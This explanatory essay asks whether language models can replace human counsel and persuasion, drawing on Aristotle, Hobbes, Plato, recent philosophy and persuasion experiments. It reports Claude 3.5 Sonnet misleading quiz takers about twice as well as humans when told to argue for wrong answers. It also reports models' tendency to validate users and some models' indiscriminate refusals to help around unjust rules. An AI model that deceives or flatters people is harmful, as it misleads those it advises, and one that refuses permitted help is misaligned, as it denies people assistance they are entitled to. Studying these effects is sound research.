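# Whether language models can take over counsel and persuasion from humans

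## What are counsel and persuasion, and what would it mean for machines to take them over?

Counsel is advice about what someone should do, given for that person's benefit. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons or appeals that the person can examine and reject. Friends, priests, doctors and politicians have long done both, and language models now do too. These models are trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can hold a conversation on almost any subject. Whether people can or should hand counsel and persuasion over to them is partly an old question, because philosophers since Plato have argued about what makes advice good and persuasion honest. Most measurements of how well language models advise and persuade date from 2025 and 2026.

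Many people already ask machines for advice, but no single figure measures how many. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT and that practical guidance, which also includes tutoring and how-to instructions, is among the leading uses. In the United States, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half used chatbots, a quarter or less used them for medical advice, and one in ten used them for emotional support. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, comes closer to counting counsel. Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and had 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and careers each made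 up about a quarter of those 38,000, relationships 12% and money 11%. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) brings together other surveys and usage data, which suggest that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. Some of these percentages count people and others count conversations, so they don't contradict one another.

### Aristotle and Hobbes

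Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, has influenced later writers more than any other account of persuasion. It defines rhetoric as "the faculty of observing in any given case the available means of persuasion". A speaker can master this art and still lose the vote, much as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover.

Aristotle found three means of persuasion in speech. The first is argument, usually in a short form called the enthymeme, which leaves the hearer to fill in a familiar premise. A speaker who tells Greeks that Dorieus won at the Olympic games doesn't need to add that the prize is a crown. The second is the speaker's character. People believe a speaker who seems credible, especially when certainty is impossible and opinions divide, and Aristotle wanted this credibility to come from the speech itself and not from prior reputation.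 The third is the hearer's emotion, because people judge differently when they feel friendly than when they feel hostile. Aristotle distrusted teachers of rhetoric who taught little besides emotional appeal, and wrote that moving a judge to anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* reports that scholars still disagree about whether Aristotle's speaker may use manipulative and deceptive devices. It does find a minimum standard in his text: the speech should address the point at issue, and the hearers should end up judging the case instead of surrendering to one side. His teacher Plato had been more hostile to rhetoric, treating it in the *Gorgias* as persuasion without knowledge.

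Aristotle sorted speeches by what the hearer has to do. Jurors decide about the past, spectators at a ceremony listen to praise or blame, and members of an assembly decide about the future. The speech an assembly hears, which he called deliberative, urges people to do something or not to do it, and he added that private counsellors do the same. Counsel makes sense only on matters that depend on the people deliberating, because advice is useless about what happens by necessity or luck. It is judged by whether the proposed course will do good or harm, and ultimately by the happiness of those who must choose.

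On this view counsel is one kind of persuasion. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), distinguished the two. He began by observing that a commander, a counsellor or someone urging a crowd can all say "do this", and that the words alone don't show which of them is speaking. A commander gives no reason except his own will, and Hobbes concluded that commands serve the speaker. In counsel, the speaker's reasons come from the benefit to the hearer. It follows that nobody can have a duty to take advice, since the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it, but someone who promises in advance to follow counsel turns it into a command.

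Hobbes's third category is exhortation, or "counsel vehemently pressed". The exhorter openly wants the advice followed, and appeals to the hearers' passions with metaphors and examples where a counsellor would reason strictly. Hobbes inferred that exhortation mainly serves the exhorter, since nobody had asked for the vehemence. This inference seems too broad, because a woman who begs her father to see a doctor is vehement for his sake. But Hobbes was right to suspect exhorters' motives, and that suspicion leads to his first condition for a good counsellor, which is to have no interest that conflicts with the hearer's. He also required clear reasoning, long experience of the matter in hand and access to the relevant facts. He made an exception to the need for experience where infallible rules exist, as in geometry, because someone who has learned the rules gives better counsel there than someone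 who has only experience, however long.

He also thought that exhortation works only on a multitude, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the reasons. A chatbot fits neither case, because it talks to millions of people, each of whom is alone with it and free to interrupt.

### One decision and the ways to influence it

Suppose Joan's father is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter, and Joan has to decide whether to move him into a care home. This is a matter for counsel in Aristotle's sense because it concerns the future, it is up to the family, and sensible people would disagree about it.

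Joan wants information if she asks what the home charges and how many staff work at night, and counsel if she asks "Should I move him?" Anthropic made the same distinction when it classified conversations, leaving out requests for facts or for opinions in general terms. A nurse who has visited the father might answer that Joan should first try a carer at night, because both falls happened on the way to the bathroom and he would miss his garden if he moved. Joan can weigh those reasons and ignore them. The example also shows that Hobbes's definition is incomplete, because it mentions only the benefit of the person who receives the advice, in this case Joan. Her father has more at stake, and advice that makes her life easier could make his worse.

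Joan's brother has decided that the home is right, and he sets out to persuade her. He shows her figures on falls and describes the night he found their father on the kitchen floor. He may be tired of driving over every weekend and want the move partly for himself. This is still persuasion, which doesn't have to serve the hearer. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes it as working through reasons that people can inspect and reject. The nurse has given counsel even if Joan does nothing, because counsel doesn't have to move the hearer at all.

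The brother could also stop reasoning with Joan. He could invent a third fall, or tell her that a loving daughter wouldn't hesitate. He could make her doubt her own memory until she relied on his, or sulk until she gave in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists such tactics and reports that philosophers have not found one definition that fits them all. Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often because it stays hidden, but guilt trips and nagging are easy to notice. Others define it as trickery, which leads the target into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or attention to the wrong thing. That covers the invented fall and the guilt but not the sulking, which is better described as pressure. For judging machines, the most useful part is what the first two accounts share, influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing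 their judgement.

Two hard cases remain, and both matter for machines that write fluently. The first is an appeal to emotion, which need not be manipulative if the emotion fits the facts, as Joan's fear does if their father really did lie on that floor for hours. The second is a true statement worded to influence a choice. In the encyclopedia's example, a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate, knowing that more patients agree when they hear it that way. Philosophers dispute whether that is manipulation.

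If the brother pays for their father's daytime carers and threatens to stop unless Joan signs the papers, he is coercing her by changing what she can choose. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the encyclopedia quotes, wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation perverts the way the person decides among them.

### Task, role and practice

Now suppose that Joan types the whole story into a chatbot. The developer trained the chatbot's model first on text and then further to shape how it behaves, for instance to answer helpfully. The model composes its answer a fragment at a time, computing at each step which continuation is likely given everything in the conversation so far. That includes any instructions from the deployer, the company or person who offers the model to users, which Joan usually can't see. The model's only information about her father is Joan's account,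 unless someone supplies more.

If the machine's answer is as good as the nurse's, and suggests a night carer for the same reasons, the machine has done the *task* of counsel, which is to produce the words. Researchers can test this by having judges compare the two answers without knowing who wrote which.

The nurse also holds the *role* of trusted adviser. She has seen the bathroom, she will be back next week, and she has to answer for her advice if it is reckless. A machine does not acquire any of this by producing the same words. It is also unclear whom Joan would be trusting. In *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, Hinton (2025) argues that behind the character a model displays in its text there is a "zero persona", meaning the people who create and control the system and who chose the values it was trained on. If so, Hobbes's condition about conflicting interests applies to them too. Aristotle's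 idea of character covers only part of this. A model may well seem credible through its words alone, which is the kind of credibility he wanted from a speech, but Joan also has reason to ask who would stand by the advice if it went wrong. A person can also hold the role while doing the task badly, as when Joan's oldest friend gives muddled advice but is still the one she rings first.

The *practice* is the human custom as a whole. When Joan, her brother and their father argue about the move, the father gets a hearing, and the others may learn what he fears. Even a perfect recommendation from outside the family would provide neither. So even if a machine could hold the role of adviser for Joan, that would not mean families should stop advising one another. That depends on what the custom is worth to them, which comparing answers cannot measure.

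The same split applies to advocacy. If the brother has a model write the letter that wins Joan over, the model has done the persuading, but he remains the advocate, with his own reasons and his name on the letter. This is partial automation, in which machines do some of the advising or persuading and people do the rest.

### How an experiment measures a change of mind

Most experiments on persuasion follow one design. Researchers might ask 2,000 volunteers how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that an old person who keeps falling should move into care. A computer then randomly assigns each volunteer to talk with a model that argues for the move or to join a control group that chats about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. If the average is then 58 among those who heard the argument and 48 in the control group, the effect is 10 points. Researchers need the control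 group because some people change their answers anyway, either because they reconsider or because a pleasant chat improves their mood. Random assignment ensures that the groups differ beforehand only by chance. Many researchers also preregister the study by publishing their question and planned analysis before they collect data, so that they can't measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that showed an effect.

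Simon compares a ten-point shift to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest not at all.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. If the answers in the example have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect is (58 − 48) / 25 = 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person who heard the argument scored higher than about two-thirds of the control group. Researchers must also decide whom to count. The intent-to-treat effect is the average over everyone assigned to a conversation, including those who never opened it. If only half opened it and the rest didn't change their answers, a 10-point effect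 on those who opened it becomes a 5-point effect overall.

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows how much the choice of figure matters. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, either about their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups reported having followed the advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group. The difference is 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). The paper also reports it as a 27% increase, since 75.6 is 27% larger than 59.5. The 75.6%, 16-point and 27% figures are all correct, but only the 16-point figure measures how many percentage points the advice sessions added to the share of people who reported following advice.

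We can measure persuasion by how much someone's opinion shifts, but this is a poor way to measure counsel. Joan might talk to an excellent adviser and keep her original view for better reasons, and her rating on a 0 to 100 opinion scale would not change. Testing counsel requires checking whether the advice was sound and how people fared after taking it.

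## Is there a reason in principle why a machine could not give counsel?

Some philosophers think no such test could settle the matter, because counsel requires something a machine lacks. The two oldest arguments for this view come from Plato and Aristotle, neither of whom was writing about machines. A third, recent argument, by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, concerns whether truths about value cohere enough for a model to learn them. The fourth concerns what a speaker must be like for their words to count as advice. None of the four shows that a machine must do the task of counsel badly. The fourth does give a good reason to doubt that a machine can hold the adviser's role, but that reason depends at least as much on how people treat machines as on how capable machines are.

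### Plato's cook and doctor

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates compares rhetoric with cookery. A doctor knows which foods are good for people, but he would starve if he had to compete before a jury of boys against a cook, who knows what people like to eat. Socrates calls cookery a knack rather than a craft, because the cook has only noticed what people enjoy. Medicine has investigated the nature of the patient and the cause of its own procedures, and "has some account to give of each of these things" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation). Socrates classes rhetoric with cookery as a kind of flattery, which aims to please an audience and ignores what is best for it.

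Turned against machines, the argument runs like this:

1. An adviser must know what is good for the person who asks, and be able to explain why the advice serves that good.
2. Someone who has only learned what pleases people can't do this, however well they speak.
3. A language model has only learned what pleases people.
4. So a language model can't give counsel.

Socrates demanded reasons and despised flattery. Critics of GPT-4 and similar models add that a model recombines earlier text without any reason for writing one thing rather than another, and that the familiar-sounding result panders to its readers. The way developers train models lends this some support. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, describes a common step after the initial training on text, in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the raters, and its scores guide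 the rest of the training. This is uncomfortably close to Socrates' example of letting boys judge the cook. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper on language models and online advice, names training on human ratings as a plausible cause of models' tendency to validate and hedge.

But a model trained on approval may learn more than how to win it. Medical students have to please their examiners, and most do so by learning medicine. If raters tend to prefer good advice, a model can raise its score by learning what makes advice good. Queloz himself warns that we can infer little from a training objective about how a model meets it.

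Models can also produce the kind of account Plato asked for. If Joan asks why she should try a night carer before a care home, the model will give her reasons, probably sensible ones. It is harder to know whether those reasons influenced its answer. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, notes that current models easily produce a justification for any side of a question. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) criticises researchers for scoring only a model's final answers, which leaves it unclear whether the right ones came from valid reasoning. But a strict demand for an account would also disqualify many good human advisers. Doctors relieved headaches with aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works.

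Plato's argument is about the task of giving counsel, and evidence could refute it. Researchers would have to show that models give people unwelcome advice when the welcome advice would be bad for them. Queloz cites an experiment in which people rated practical advice from GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. Plato would have objected to relying on such ratings, because people may prefer advice that pleases them, just as they may prefer a cook's food to a doctor's treatment.

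### Practical wisdom without a life

Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can become good geometers, but that nobody expects them to have practical wisdom (phronesis), the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. A bright student can learn the universal truths of geometry quickly, but practical wisdom also requires familiarity with particulars, which comes only through years of experience. Aristotle also held that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because someone clever but bad will find efficient ways to bad ends.

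If good counsel requires practical wisdom, and practical wisdom requires experience, an eye for particulars and good character, then a language model seems unable to give good counsel. It has never looked after a parent, it knows Joan's father only from her description, and it has not formed habits of honesty or kindness by living among people. Even if it excelled at mathematics, it would seem to lack practical wisdom, like Aristotle's young geometer.

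Defenders of machine advice can reply that experience matters because of the judgement it produces. If a model reaches equally good judgements another way, the person asking has no reason to care how. The text that models learn from also includes the recorded experience of many people who did look after a parent. On this view, which we can call the argument from performance, all that matters about an adviser's judgement is whether it is reliably good in particular cases.

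Lazar, who has done some of the most direct work on this question, defines normative competence as "the ability to recognize, understand, and act on reasons". His group has mostly tested recognition and understanding. In an April 2025 experiment, models and people read twelve short cases, picked out the morally relevant features, said what reasons those features gave, and argued for a conclusion. Human judges who didn't know which answers came from machines rated the models' answers at least as highly as the people's. When the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases, the models' performance fell relative to the humans'.

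Twelve cases is very few, so the group generated more than 4,000 and kept the best 1,000, ranging from intimate relationships to public life. They asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then asked again after burying the case in irrelevant detail, placing it inside a long chat or adding deliberate diversions. The lists stayed much the same. This shows that the models were hard to distract, but it is weaker evidence that their lists were right, because each model's answers were compared with its own earlier ones.

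Researchers at New York University and the company Scale AI built MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas with detailed marking criteria written by philosophers. The best models scored only about 60 to 70%, though nobody knew what a person would have scored. In another study, Lazar and Menghang Zhu had models write the criteria instead, and under the benchmark's own scoring method the models' performance rose as high as 89%. The philosophers' criteria were also more often ambiguous, and removing the ambiguities significantly improved the models' scores on them, which suggests that the higher scores were not simply a result of judging models by standards that models wrote. Lazar concludes that reasoning about single written cases is "either solved or solvable". *Artificial Persons* (2026) reaches a compatible view by philosophical argument. It finds no conceptual bar to an artificial system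 judging and acting in light of moral norms, and credits the leading models with reasoning coherently about how general commitments apply to particular situations.

The weak point in all this is that the cases are written descriptions. Lazar concedes that someone who has summarized a real choice in under 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested the ethical competence of language models between 2020 and 2025, and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing tests record what models seem to value but not whether they can apply principles to specific cases.

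Joan's nurse noticed that both falls happened on the way to the bathroom. If Joan never noticed this, she won't type it, and it will come up only if the model's questions prompt it. That is a real disadvantage, but a friend on the telephone has it too, and better access could reduce it. Lazar's group has started testing models on 190 labelled clips of first-person video, but it has no human scores for comparison and makes no firm claims yet.

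Character is harder to test than perception. The same group studied how models respond when someone wants help getting around a rule that is unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. Helping would have harmed nobody in these cases, and the group added control cases in which refusing was clearly right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was almost as indiscriminate in helping. Claude and Google's Gemini did better, but every model deferred to rules somewhat too much. A human adviser who always sided with the rulebook would lack practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense, however well they wrote about ethics. Lazar attributes the problem to how developers train the models rather than to a limit on what the models can do, and the differences between companies fit that explanation.

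*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that a system built on optimisation can't follow norms, because following a norm requires treating some boundaries as fixed and being able to stop when one is reached. A doctor does this by refusing to trade a patient's welfare for efficiency. If the argument is right, strong enough pressure to cross a boundary should eventually make the model cross it, and researchers can test for that. If no test ever found this failure, it would be hard to explain what difference the missing capacity made to the model's advice.

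The appeal to practical wisdom, as an argument about the task, can therefore be tested, and for written cases the evidence already counts against it. Defining practical wisdom as something that comes from a life would put the claim beyond testing, but would give Joan no reason to expect worse advice from a machine. The point about character also concerns the role, because Joan can't check every recommendation and has to rely on her adviser to behave well in situations that nobody has tested. Aristotle's view also has a consequence for the practice, since people who develop judgement by using it might lose it by handing it over. That would be a drawback of machine counsel, but it wouldn't prove that machines can't provide it.

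### Values that do not fit together

Queloz begins with a remark that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made in a 2024 interview. Amodei said that gaps and errors in the training data need not hold models back, because true things connect in a "relatively simple web" and lies don't fit into it.

Queloz agrees that many truths behave this way, and borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. If a three-by-three grid contains a single cross, and you know that it is in the middle row but not in the right-hand square of that row, you can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. Someone who knows enough truths of this kind can recover missing ones and catch false ones, as a detective catches colluding witnesses when their story eventually clashes with an established fact. Queloz doubts that current models make much use of these connections, but in principle they could.

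His argument is that they can't do the same with values:

1. Where truths support one another, a model can use the ones it has to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data.
2. Truths about value support one another much less than truths about, say, geography.
3. So a model will find it harder to get beyond its training data about values.

The claim about values rests on value pluralism, which Queloz takes mainly from Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. Pluralists hold that there are several basic values, that these often conflict, and that no common unit exists for adding up the gains and losses. Joan ought to keep her father safe, and she ought to let him stay with the garden he loves. Both obligations can be real even though they conflict, whereas two atlases that disagree about whether Paris is west of Prague can't both be right. Whichever obligation Joan acts on, she will regret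 not meeting the other. If she moves her father, she may try to make amends by driving him back to the garden on Sundays. She can still have good reasons for putting safety first this winter, but neither she nor a model can deduce from the facts about safety how much the garden should count.

Not everyone accepts pluralism. Utilitarians measure every good by its contribution to a single value, and Kantians hold that genuine duties never conflict, so both would expect moral truths to fit together more neatly than Queloz does. Even assuming pluralism, Queloz concludes only that values will be harder for models to handle, and he allows that other ways of getting beyond the training data may emerge.

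Human advisers face the same untidy values and have far less text to learn from. Joan's nurse can't deduce the worth of the garden. She judges by comparison with the many families she has seen make this choice, and models also learn from examples. She may also draw on knowing what it is like to be frightened of falling or to leave a home. That possibility brings us back to Aristotle, and to testing whether her judgements turn out better than a model's.

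In one experiment, Lazar's group took 100 statements describing something good or bad and wrote seven versions of each, each clearly more worth choosing than the one before. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times over. A coherent chooser should pick the statement more often as it improves. The best models scored between 70 and 80% on this measure, against 10% for a model with only the initial training on text. They seemed more coherent on subjects close to their later training in good behaviour, as Queloz would predict if models extrapolate poorly about values. But pluralism can't explain all of the failure, because more of an undisputed good is better on any theory of value, and a model that misses this is being inconsistent.

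Queloz also distinguishes getting advice from deciding. "What should I do?" can be a request for the best course given all the relevant considerations, and a nurse or a model can answer that. Once Joan has the answer, she still has to ask herself whether she will really do it. Even if she resolved always to obey the machine, she would have to decide when and how to act. She has more to decide when the options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal enough to settle by tossing a coin. Joan then has to work out what matters most to her. Queloz describes this as finding out something about herself, which nobody else can do for her.

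Queloz's argument limits human advisers just as much as machines. He writes that the agent can't offload the judgement onto "anyone else", which includes Joan's nurse, her priest and her oldest friend. So the argument rules out letting either a machine or a brother decide for Joan. But Queloz accepts "advisory input" from a machine, which is what counsel is. Hobbes had already pointed out that advice leaves the decision with the hearer.

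Queloz also thinks that Kaleido, a model researchers built to represent conflicting values, could remind people of things they had overlooked. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates a hundred considerations, discards the irrelevant and repeated ones, and scores the rest by how relevant they are and whether they support or oppose the action. But the researchers trained Kaleido on examples that GPT-4 had generated, so a high relevance score means roughly that GPT-4 would have been likely to mention that value. It doesn't measure how much the value matters to the person deciding.

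It would be natural to conclude that a good machine adviser must know its user's values. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, separates generic advisers, which reason from a built-in creed such as Stoicism or utilitarianism, from personalised ones, which try to help users by their own lights. Queloz's argument is awkward for the personalised kind. A model could learn which considerations have weighed with Joan in the past, but if her values don't form a system, her past choices may not reveal what should weigh most now. She might also be changing. Lang calls this the anchoring problem: a personalised adviser has to choose between the person the user has been and the person the user is trying to become. (Lang's own solution is an adviser that reasons together with its user.)

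Leuenberger's *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025) concludes that the personal nature of deliberation counts in favour of general advisers. Queloz's reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), takes up this argument but contends that general advisers have limits too. His earlier paper suggests why. A general adviser can lay out the considerations on each side, but its conclusion will be about what anyone in Joan's position should do, and that may not settle what Joan should do. For her purposes, the general adviser still looks safer because it is less likely to present a guess about her as her own considered view.

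Better results on unfamiliar cases would refute the claim that models extrapolate badly about values, since that claim is about how well they do the task. The claim that only Joan can make Joan's decision is about what deciding is, so no experiment could refute it. This second claim matters most for the practice of counsel, because people may want to make some decisions themselves even when someone else would have chosen better.

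### The same words from a friend and from a model

Suppose Joan receives two messages, one from her oldest friend and one from a chatbot. Both read: "Try a carer at night before you move him. Both falls were on the way to the bathroom, and he'd miss the garden." They give her the same reasons, which she can check in the same way, and a panel that saw only the text would have to give both messages the same mark.

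Yet she may feel that only her friend has advised her. Philosophers call something a person does by speaking, such as promising or apologising, a "speech act". It takes more than the right words, since a parrot that squawks "I promise" hasn't promised anything. On this argument, advising someone requires believing that the course is good for them, intending to help them, and having the standing to be held to what one said. A model has no beliefs, intentions or standing, so what it produces is not advice, even if it matches good advice word for word.

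The usual reply is that this is only a point about vocabulary. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) quotes a version of this reply from Freiman and Miller, who imagine an airport loudspeaker announcement. Passengers learn the same thing from the same sentence whether an employee or a computer produced it, even if we call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" on the grounds that computers can't assert anything.

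Almotahari accepts that arguments from belief and intention fall to this reply, and offers a different one. It rests on the work of Paul Grice, who held that conversation depends on cooperation: speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear because they are helping each other get somewhere. Almotahari calls the attitude behind this "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's aim in the conversation and to act accordingly. The argument then goes as follows:

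1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the listener.
2. When one partner in a shared project has that respect, the other owes it in return.
3. Nobody owes it to a present-day language model.
4. So present-day models don't have it, and are not cooperative speakers.
5. Asserting something, in the full sense of giving one's word, requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models can't assert anything.

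Almotahari uses two everyday cases to argue that nobody owes a model respect. Joan would owe her friend an explanation or an apology if she walked away while the friend was in mid-sentence, but she would owe a chatbot nothing if she closed the browser tab while it was still answering. Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots, but Almotahari compares them to video game players who dislike hurting animals in the game even though they know the animals aren't real.

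This explains a difference between Joan's two messages that the loudspeaker reply misses, which is that her friend has given her word and the chatbot hasn't. Still, the inference from what we owe a model to what the model is like seems weak. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to weigh someone's aims and act on them, and a machine might have that disposition without being the kind of thing anyone can wrong. Almotahari recognises one-sided cases, such as an adult talking with a very young child, where the adult shows respect and the child owes nothing back, but classes them as looking after someone rather than as fully cooperative conversation. Much counsel looks like that too, however, especially when the person who needs it is frightened or ill.

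The argument also doesn't show that a machine couldn't do the task of giving counsel. Almotahari grants that people might get knowledge from a reliable model, and compares this with the way some animals signal to one another or with reading a clock, which is useful even though it doesn't care about the person reading it.

How much the missing speaker matters depends on what Joan can check. She can confirm where the falls happened, and that reason is just as good whoever supplied it. But if the message had been "I've known your dad for thirty years, and he would never forgive you," its force would depend almost entirely on who sent it. Her friend could offer this as testimony, but it would be false coming from a chatbot. With most advice, Joan can follow some of the reasoning and has to take the rest on trust.

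It is less clear what standing is, and whether a machine could acquire it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* treats it as a capacity that depends on how a system is built. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that people give one another standing when they keep track of who has committed to what, so it is a mistake to look for it inside a machine. The second view fits ordinary advisers better. Joan's friend has standing because Joan and everyone who knows them both will hold the friend to what she said, and a doctor has it partly because a medical board can take away a licence. On this view, a model's standing would depend on how people and institutions decided to treat it. They might also give the model no standing and hold its deployer responsible, as they hold a publisher responsible for a guidebook.

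Some roles may demand more than accountability. Wiseman argues in *Generative AI Cannot Replace a Spiritual Companion or Spiritual Advisor* that spiritual companionship is a relationship between two beings with bodies, and that an exchange of text reduces it to problem-solving. A chatbot that wrote wiser letters than any priest would not refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the text. A machine fails by definition for people who want a companion in Wiseman's sense, since they want another person there, but other people want only a good answer to a hard question.

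The argument from speech acts is therefore about the role, and comparing texts can't refute it, because the two messages were identical from the start. The conclusion could change if the facts did. Almotahari allows that a future system might qualify as a cooperative speaker if disrespect could really harm it, and a law that made someone answerable for machine advice would supply part of what Joan's chatbot lacks. Without such changes, only Joan's friend will owe her an explanation for suggesting the night carer if the arrangement turns out badly.

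## Do language models change minds better than human persuaders?

The best language models now shift people's opinions further than human persuaders do. In typed conversations with strangers, models from 2025 and 2026 outperformed ordinary people, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, even though the experts could win large bonuses. Most of the shift had disappeared when researchers asked again five to ten months later. The researchers did not test face-to-face conversation or persuaders whom the listener already knew. The change has been quick, since as recently as 2021 a machine built specifically for debating was losing to good human debaters.

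### Machines in formal debates

That machine was Project Debater, which Noam Slonim and colleagues built at IBM. It wrote opening statements and rebuttals from material it found in an archive of 400 million newspaper articles and Wikipedia pages. The team asked people to score transcripts of speeches on topics such as subsidised preschool, without telling them who had made each speech. Only expert debaters scored higher on opening statements, but the system had yet to win a debate, according to a press release from Nature Asia. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim called its results over 80 topics "somewhat inferior on average" to those of experts.

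General-purpose language models have since caught up. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing which side was the machine. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality.

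In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 13 computer science students and nine systems built on three language models debate British government policy on health care, immigration and welfare. Software tracked what each speaker had committed to, and a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. More than 3,000 people compared excerpts from the transcripts, and they ranked all nine machines above all 13 students. Under the formal rules, the machines ranked much lower and the students were competitive with them. This suggests that the raters were rewarding something other than logic, but the formal ranking has weaknesses too. A language model sorted the students' sentences into claims, reasons and concessions, and only 36 of the 192 debates put a human against a machine.

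All these judges were onlookers, and an onlooker can award a debate to the better speaker without changing their own opinion. A high score from the audience is therefore only indirect evidence of persuasion. In the more useful experiments, the persuader talks directly with the person whose mind is supposed to change.

### Early contests between models and people

Early findings were mixed. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024) surveyed studies published between 2022 and 2024. Models were more persuasive than humans in some, equally persuasive in others and slightly less persuasive in a few. In one of those few, 43.5% of people agreed with the message of propaganda written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, compared with 47.4% for propaganda written by humans.

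Most of this work tested single written messages. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) instead had 900 people debate a live opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant, for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. A computer assigned the sides, and everyone rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

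The odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%) when the opponent was GPT-4 with these personal facts than when it was a human without them. The study also reports this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, which is equivalent because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812. Without the personal facts, GPT-4's estimated advantage in odds was 21.9% (interval −16.2% to 77.3%), so it may have had no advantage.

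The experiment shows that GPT-4 with personal facts beat ordinary opponents, but it doesn't establish that the facts were the reason. The original article concluded that they were, but an *Author Correction* (2026) by Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation error. When they compared GPT-4 with and without the facts directly, the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

The format also made persuasion unusually hard. Participants had to argue for their assigned side, and they came out leaning further towards it, whatever their opponent had said, in every condition except the debates against GPT-4 with personal facts about them. The human opponents also had no financial reason to persuade anyone. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that tests against unmotivated people may exaggerate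 what models can do.

Liu and colleagues therefore paid both the quiz takers and the human persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader had instructions to argue for either the correct answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they had argued for.

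Quiz takers went along with Claude on 67.5% of questions and with the humans on 59.9%. These percentages make both look more influential than they were, because people would often have chosen the same answer anyway. It is more informative to compare how many questions people got right with and without a persuader:

| Persuader | Arguing for the correct answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
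| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When arguing for correct answers, human persuaders raised people's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and Claude raised it by 12.2. When arguing for wrong answers, humans lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and Claude lowered it by 15.1, so Claude was about twice as effective at misleading people.

However, the lead depended on the model. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, people did not follow the model significantly more often overall, in the statistical sense, than they had followed the humans in the first experiment. DeepSeek did persuade people more often than the humans had when arguing for wrong answers.

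Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly a point with each further question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had recognized one of its false arguments, they followed its advice on 60.5% of questions instead of 72.6%. Recognizing a human's false argument led to no such drop. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that results from a single conversation may not hold over a long acquaintance.

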